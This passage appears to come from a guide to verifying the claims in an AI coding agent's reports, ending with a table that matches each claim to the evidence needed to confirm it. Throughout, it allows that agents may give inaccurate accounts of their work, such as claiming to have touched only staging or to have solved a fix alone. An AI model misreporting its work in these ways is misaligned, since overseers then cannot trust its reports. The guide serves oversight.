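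As this example shows, a program can fail a developer's test without being open to attack. A patch may also pass every known test and still fail against an attack nobody has tried. Running the original attack, variations on it and the developers' tests can provide good support for a claim that a patch has closed one particular hole. To support the broader claim that the program is secure, a team can only collect evidence, such as long runs with generated inputs and reviews by outside specialists, and repeat the work as the program changes.

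Only the user can judge whether a change suits their purpose. Suppose the shop's accountant asks for a monthly sales file, and the agent writes one with the right totals. The code is clean and the tests pass, but the file lacks the separate line for each tax rate that the accountant's software needs. The quickest check is to have the accountant import a real month's file, and to note which version of the shop's code produced it.

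### Statements of fact in documents

Agents also write manuals, release notes and reports. If an agent adds the sentence "Refunds reach customers within five days" to the shop's help page, the diff shows only that the sentence is there. To find out whether it is true, the developer would have to look at the dates in the payment records, because the timing depends on the shop's bank.

A reviewer can use the repository to check statements about its own contents. If the manual gives the default number of search results as 20, she can look for that number in the settings. For a statement about the outside world, she has to confirm that the source exists and read the relevant passage, because a sentence can cite a real number and still be false. Hassan and colleagues, for example, misinterpreted a real figure of 29.6%.

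An agent that reports a measured result, such as "this release uses 40% less memory", should name the two commits it compared, the command it ran and the machine it used, so that someone else can repeat the measurement. These details make the claim much easier to check, though they don't prove it.

### Evidence for each kind of claim

| Claim in the agent's report | Evidence in the diff | Evidence needed |
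|---|---|---|
| The discount table is in the live database | A migration file | A read-only query of the live database |
| The new version is running | The commit that should be running | The commit hash that each server reports |
| I emailed the customers | The text of the email, or a script | The mail service's delivery log |
| I touched only the staging system | None | The provider's log of every request from credentials within the agent's reach |
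| All purchases follow the rules | A script, if the agent saved it | Database queries that test each rule |
| I reviewed every file | A written review at most | Tool results with the contents of each file, including those of subagents |
| I worked out the fix myself | The fix | The full transcript, or an environment without access to an existing fix |
| The retrained model is more accurate | A new hash and file size | Both versions run on the same held-out data |
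| The chart shows this year's sales | A changed image | The chart redrawn from a named data file |
| The page stays fast at busy times | The changed code | A load test with realistic data |
| The security hole is closed | An added check | The original attack, variations on it, and the developers' tests |
| The sales file suits the accountant | The code that writes the file | The accountant's own trial with real data |
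| Refunds arrive within five days | The sentence | Payment records |
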